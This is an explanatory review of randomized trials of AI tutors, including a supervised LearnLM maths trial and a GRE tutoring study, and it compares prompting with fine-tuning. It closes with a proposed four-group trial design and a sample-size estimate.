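The main evidence on learning from a fine-tuned tutor is a UK classroom trial of LearnLM. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the trial, in which 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools used the maths platform Eedi over seven weeks in 2025. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 students, this was always a pre-written hint matched to their mistake. The other 74 got a chat with a tutor, and the platform randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor or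 to LearnLM, which drafted messages for a human to approve.

| Correct answers after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Tutoring had a smaller advantage over a hint on questions less related to the tutoring conversation. Students tutored by LearnLM scored about 28 points higher than those given a hint when they retried the same question, but 10 points higher on the next topic. For human tutors, the lead fell from 26 points to less than 5. The results on the retried question mostly show that discussing a question helps a student answer it.

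LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic has an uncertainty interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The research team puts the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. The human tutors said they had learned new ways to ask questions from LearnLM's drafts, which may have improved their own sessions and narrowed the gap.

But LearnLM achieved these results with 17 qualified teachers checking its drafts. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw that LearnLM tended to hold back too much help when it worked alone, and the teachers may have made up for this by adjusting the pacing. The teachers had only five factual mistakes to fix in 3,617 drafts.

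The trial also can't show that fine-tuning helped. LearnLM had a detailed prompt, and no group used the untuned Gemini 2.0 Flash with the same prompt and supervising teachers. The prompt, the teachers or Gemini itself could therefore account for the 66% result on the next topic.

### Better teaching behaviour, similar gains

Northcutt and colleagues measured teaching behaviour and learning in their GRE trial, which gave general-purpose models only sparse prompts. The 2,383 adult participants took a pre-test, spent an hour with an unsupervised AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test alone.

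Students with AI tutors improved 6.2 points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two more correct answers out of 27. They did about as well as students with expert human tutors. The difference was 0.6 points in the human tutors' favour, with a 90% interval from 2.2 points in the human tutors' favour to 1.0 in the AI tutors' favour. No group practised GRE problems without a tutor, so some of the 6.2 points may come from practice rather than tutoring.

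The AI and human tutors reached these similar gains in different ways. AI tutors asked for an attempt within their first five messages in 59% to 98% of sessions, depending on the model, while human tutors did so in 10%. Part of this gap comes from the format, since the first five turns of a video call may be greetings. Several models, including the small Gemma 4 31B, scored lower than Anthropic's on teaching behaviour but still matched human tutors on learning. Northcutt and colleagues did not test whether their six teaching behaviours predict learning.

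A tutor's speed may matter more than expected. In the maths sessions, each extra ten seconds a student waited for a reply was associated with about five fewer messages from that student. Students who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems improved more. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to worry about the delay when a tutor checks every draft before sending it.

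The researchers also compared sparse and detailed prompts on the same models. The detailed prompts included advice on the GRE and several familiar norms, such as having students attempt a problem before getting a hint and asking them to explain their reasoning. The table shows the average rise in maths scores, in percentage points.

| Model | Sparse prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (pilot) | 15.2 | 8.0 |
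| Gemini 3.5 Flash (pilot) | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (pilot) | 13.6 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (later) | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (later) | 14.7 | 19.2 |

Detailed prompts did worse with all three models in the pilot and better with both later models, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. Some of the pilot groups had only nine or ten sessions, and the later groups took part at different times. The data are too limited to conclude that newer models make better use of long prompts, but they do show that a prompt full of sensible teaching norms can't be assumed to raise scores.

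### The trial that would compare the two methods

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned students to either a prompted or a fine-tuned tutor built on the same base model. However, researchers have run trials that hold nearly everything constant except the feature being tested. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one with 1,047 high-school students in Taipei. Both groups had the same Python lessons and chatbot, and only the order of the practice problems differed. Students took the final exam without digital devices.

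*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) randomly assigned students working on essays to one of two chatbots. One had several components for structured Socratic questioning, and the other used a single tutoring prompt. Both had instructions not to write any of the essay. The design is useful because a test of fine-tuning also needs a prompted tutor as its control group, rather than no AI.

A good trial would have four groups, all using the same base model:

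| | Short prompt | Careful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | Shows the default | Shows what prompting adds |
| Fine-tuned model | Shows what training adds | Shows whether the two add up |

A school choosing between the methods would mainly want to compare the untuned model given the careful prompt to the fine-tuned model given the short prompt. Comparing both models under the careful prompt would show whether fine-tuning is worth paying for if the school already has a good prompt.

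Every group should have the same problems, solutions and notes on common mistakes, because differences in this material made the Turkish result harder to interpret. The prompt should get as much time and help from teachers as the training data. If humans check the replies in any group, they should check them in all four.

Students would then take an unaided test on new problems the same day and another several weeks later, since effects can take time to appear. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compared a Socratic tutor with one that helped programming students improve their prompts. The two groups prompted similarly at first, but when they later used chatbots on their own, the students who had worked with the Socratic tutor showed better understanding.

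The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

n = 15.7 / d²

students in each. Detecting a difference of 0.18 SD, the gap between the two prompts in Turkey, would take about 485 students per group. The gap between a careful prompt and fine-tuning is probably smaller. If it is 0.1 SD, each group needs about 1,570 students, or nearly 6,300 in total. Earlier test scores could cut this by half if they explain half of the variation in results, while assigning whole classes instead of individual students would push it back up.

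A trial of that size is feasible. Li and colleagues ran a larger one, and OpenAI is already studying nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia over several months.
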